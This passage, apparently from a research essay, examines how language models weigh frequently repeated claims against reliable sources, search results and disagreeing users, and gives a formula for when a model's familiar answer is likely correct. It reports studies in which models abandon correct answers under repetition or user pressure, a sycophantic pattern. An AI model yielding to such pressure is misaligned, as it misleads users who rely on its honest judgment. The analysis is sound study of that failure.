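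Unkelbach made ease of reading a sign of falsehood for people, but none of these experiments did the same with frequency for models. A comparable experiment would train a model on text in which the most frequent claims conflict with reliable answers elsewhere. It would then introduce new claims at different frequencies and test whether the model favoured the rarer ones. The tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment suggest a model might be able to learn this. But pretraining would still reward the model for predicting the frequent claims wherever they occur, so it would have to learn separately when not to rely on them.

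### Reasoning, search and sources in the prompt

Models can reject some widely repeated falsehoods. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that people believed such myths, for example that everyone is either left-brained or right-brained, more readily than models did. These results are better than the early ones on TruthfulQA, where larger models tended to be less truthful, according to *HalluLens* (2025). But training text also includes many articles that debunk psychological myths, so a model could reject a myth because the correction is familiar too.

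Reasoning should help most when a model can retrieve other facts that conflict with the familiar claim. If it retrieves the facts that Mercury takes 88 Earth days to orbit the Sun and about 176 to go from one sunrise to the next, it can work out that Mercury's day is longer than its year. It can't use this method to reject a rumour that conflicts with nothing else it has learned. Models trained to reason may also still favour famous names, which could explain why o1-mini did worse when Abdallah and colleagues gave it more popular wrong options.

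Search can supply the missing facts, and it greatly improved GPT-5.2's answers about recent news, but the model then has to decide which sources to believe. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5, in nearly 670,000 trials for *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news site had given a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three.

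A site's reliability had little effect on how much the models changed their answers. Its popularity had about twice as much effect, which was still small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that brought their answers closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites. Some simple instructions, such as asking a model to rate the site's reliability first, improved some aspects of its judgment.

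The researchers assigned figures to sites regardless of reliability, so a model that ignored the source lost no accuracy within the experiment. Outside the experiment, a reliable site is more likely to be right. Still, the design doesn't explain why popularity should matter more than reliability. The result suggests that models may favor familiar sources as well as familiar claims.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers over that from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. The models thus seem to make the same mistake as the people who took one person's repeated opinion for the opinion of several people.

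Models may also abandon correct answers that nothing in the prompt contradicts. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which 21 models were given 100 statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk, and then asked whether a true statement was correct. The models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Statements from well-known fiction generally had less effect.

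A good test of search must include cases where the model should keep its original answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the choice between conflicting sources as an open problem. It proposes testing the same question under three conditions, with a correct update, with a plausible but false update, and with too little evidence to decide. A model that believed every document would do well with the correct update but badly with the false one.

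### When a user disagrees

How firmly a model should hold to a familiar answer depends on how valid familiarity is in the domain. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model's familiarity favours A, and a user says the answer is B. Let v be the validity of familiarity in this domain and u the share of such questions that the user gets right. Since the two disagree, either familiarity is right and the user is wrong, or the reverse. The probability that A is correct is

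p(A) = v × (1 − u) / [v × (1 − u) + (1 − v) × u]

If the user is right 70% of the time and familiarity is 95% valid, this is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or about 89%. If familiarity is only 55% valid, it is 0.165 / (0.165 + 0.315), or about 34%.

| Validity of familiarity | Probability that the model's answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 95% | 89% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 55% | 34% |

The model should keep its answer in the first two cases and prefer the user's in the last, although the user is equally reliable in all of them. The model can't simply use its own confidence as v, because that confidence may only reflect how often the answer appears in its training text.

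The formula assumes that, whichever answer is correct, the user is as likely to be wrong when familiarity is right as when it is wrong. This fails if the user learned from the same texts as the model. Their shared errors then make a disagreement stronger evidence for the answer of whichever is more accurate, familiarity or the user. For example, if familiarity is 95% valid and the user shares all its errors, they disagree only when the user alone is wrong, so A, the familiar answer, is certain to be correct.

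The formula also assumes that users object equally often whether they are right or wrong. If users who are right are twice as likely to object, perhaps because they have checked, the odds in favour of A halve, so the 89% falls to 80% and the 34% to 21%. The 70% must also be the user's accuracy over all such questions, because their accuracy in disputes with the model would already give us the answer we want.

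*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tells models what percentage of earlier questions a source got right and also finds that more credible sources influence models more. Researchers could use the same method to compare a model's change of mind with the formula, if they had an estimate of v.

To estimate how often familiarity leads a model to the right answer, a developer could sample questions from a narrow domain, such as current tax rates or causes of death, and look up the answers in official records. Using the most common answers on the web instead would be circular, because frequency is what makes an answer familiar. The developer would then see which option the model gives the higher probability, without reasoning or search, and calculate the share that are right. The questions should resemble those that users dispute, because familiarity may work much better on easy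 ones.

The sample also has to be large enough to estimate validity precisely. If familiarity points to the right answer on 80 of 100 questions, the 95% interval for its validity runs from about 72% to 88%. In a dispute with the same user, the probability that the model is right could then range from 52% to 76%. With 400 questions and the same 80% rate, that probability would range from about 58% to 69%. Developers would have to repeat the measurement as laws change or campaigns add new text.
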